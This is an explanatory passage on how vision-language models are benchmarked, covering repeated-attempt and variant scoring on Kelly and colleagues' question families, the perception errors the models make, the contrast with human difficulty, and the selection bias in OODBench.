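Kelly and colleagues combined repeated attempts and altered questions in one test. Their 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. All four questions in a family test the same skill, though the right answer may change. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

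Requiring a model to answer correctly every time lowers its score even if the questions never change. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has a 0.97⁵ = 0.86 chance of being right five times in a row. The exam's best five models did about as well on the stricter requirement of sixteen correct answers, four to each of the four questions in a family. The results can be used to separate the effect of repeating a question from the effect of varying it.

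| Model | One try | Four out of four on the same question | Sixteen out of sixteen across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Average of the best five | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

Repeating the same question lowered the score of the best five models by only 1.3 points, because they tended to get a question either always right or always wrong. Adding the three variants lowered it by another 9.7 points. Most of this second drop comes from having to get four questions right instead of one, since a model that passes 95.5% of single questions would pass four unrelated ones only 83% of the time (0.955⁴), which is slightly worse than the actual result. The variants were also about as hard as the originals, and scores on the two differed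 by at most 4.5 points for each of the top 12 models, so the lower family score does not show that rewording made the questions harder on average.

A small detail can make a model fail at a skill it otherwise has. Each of the top 12 models made errors in some families of four questions. In 61% to 85% of those families, depending on the model, it erred on just one question and got the other three right on all six recorded attempts. If the failures came from missing skills, a model would mostly get all four questions right or all four wrong.

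Different models often failed on the same variant. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. As with ImageNet networks, a second model may therefore be a poor check on the first.

### Errors in seeing

Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Many were near misses, and more than half of the miscounts were off by one or had a single wrong element. An AI model sorted the errors by cause, and a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

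At least 73% of the models' wrong answers were on questions with pictures, but that share depends on how many such questions the exam contains. Pictures accompanied 58% of the questions, so the models were wrong about twice as often on questions with pictures as on those without. In a service whose users rarely send pictures, most failures would come from text-only questions.

Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon spent more effort on each answer, the share of mathematical and symbolic families it got entirely right rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while its score on visual families rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A model that misreads a picture may reason correctly from the wrong facts. Common image corruptions such as glass blur also reduce vision-language models' accuracy, but most of the exam's pictures caused errors without such corruption.

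In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the key condition had been changed. These errors resemble those in MATH-Perturb and still occurred in models released more than a year later.

### Who finds the questions easy

Kelly and colleagues asked four people to answer each original question without a calculator or other aids. On the questions in the final exam, they were right 90.8% of the time, usually within about a minute. The best models were more accurate than these people on a single try. The researchers attribute all the human mistakes to slips rather than unclear questions. They did not test people on the variants or ask them to repeat a question, so human performance on the sixteen-out-of-sixteen requirement is unknown. A person who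 made independent slips at the same rate would answer all four variants correctly in a single pass only 68% of the time.

People and models had trouble with different kinds of questions. On all 315 original questions considered for the exam, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%). On the original questions that made it into the exam, models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better.

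How the researchers chose questions could exaggerate this contrast. They wrote questions they expected people to find easy, and kept an original only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four attempts. This left out questions that are hard for both people and models or easy for both, which are the ones most likely to produce a positive correlation. This selection also makes the exam harder for models than a random sample of everyday questions would be, although 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers finished collecting questions.

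Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test that needs graduate-level expertise, used a similar filter. It excluded any question that a leading model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025. Such a filter guarantees low scores at first, whether the questions are easy or hard for people.

### Images that other models choose

Models had an even more direct role in choosing the data for OODBench, a set of about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in ordinary photographs and street scenes. Lin and colleagues wanted common objects that are easy to overlook because they are not the main subject or have an unusual form. They used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to measure how well each object's name matched the picture. They counted an object as shifted if the match was very weak or if another name matched better. They put objects flagged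 by only one model in an easier group and those flagged by both in a harder one.

| Model | Ordinary cases | One model flagged the case | Both models flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. Two of the smaller models, LLaVA-NeXT and DeepSeek-VL, missed more than half of the objects in the harder group. This kind of error would be dangerous in a car, because a pedestrian at the edge of the picture matters as much as one in the middle.

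The method is partly circular because it uses two models that link pictures with text to find difficult cases, then shows that other such models also do poorly on them. Some of the tested models use CLIP to process their images. The results are good evidence that the models share weaknesses, but weaker evidence that the cases lie outside their training data, because a small or half-hidden object can be hard to recognise however often it appears in training.

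For models with public training data, Lin and colleagues have evidence of a shift besides the drop in accuracy, since they report that the data contained very few matching pairs of pictures and names. For closed models such as GPT-4o, however, they infer the shift from the same drop in accuracy that the shift is supposed to cause. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other models changed the tested models' accuracy by at most about two points, but the replacements also learned to match pictures with text, so they may well have the same weaknesses.

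Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the harder group from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.0% to 78.1%. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### Hard problems and easy mistakes

The models that miscount mugs belong to a generation of AI that can do mathematics almost no person can. Kelly and colleagues mention two examples from 2026: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, made with AI's help, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The contrast with the counting errors shows that problems that are harder for people are not always harder for AI.

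Part of the contrast comes from how people measure success. A mathematician can let a model attempt a proof many times and keep the one that passes a proof checker. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof. Someone who asks an everyday question usually takes the first answer. A model that is right 97% of the time then gives a wrong answer to three users in a hundred, with nothing to mark it as wrong. On Humanity's First Exam, the best models got at least one of sixteen attempts right in every family, so they score perfectly by the standard that people apply to open problems.

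Difficulty for people can predict where models fail within one kind of task. Every model in MATH-Perturb, for example, did worse on the harder versions of the same problems. But difficulty predicts failure poorly across different kinds of task, such as proving theorems and counting objects, and it does not reliably predict how sensitive a model is to changes in a task. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic link between the difficulty of an agent's task and how well the agent handled paraphrases, changed tools or failures. To find out whether a model can read a chart or count the people in a photograph, developers therefore have to test those tasks directly, several times and in several versions, even if they seem trivial.
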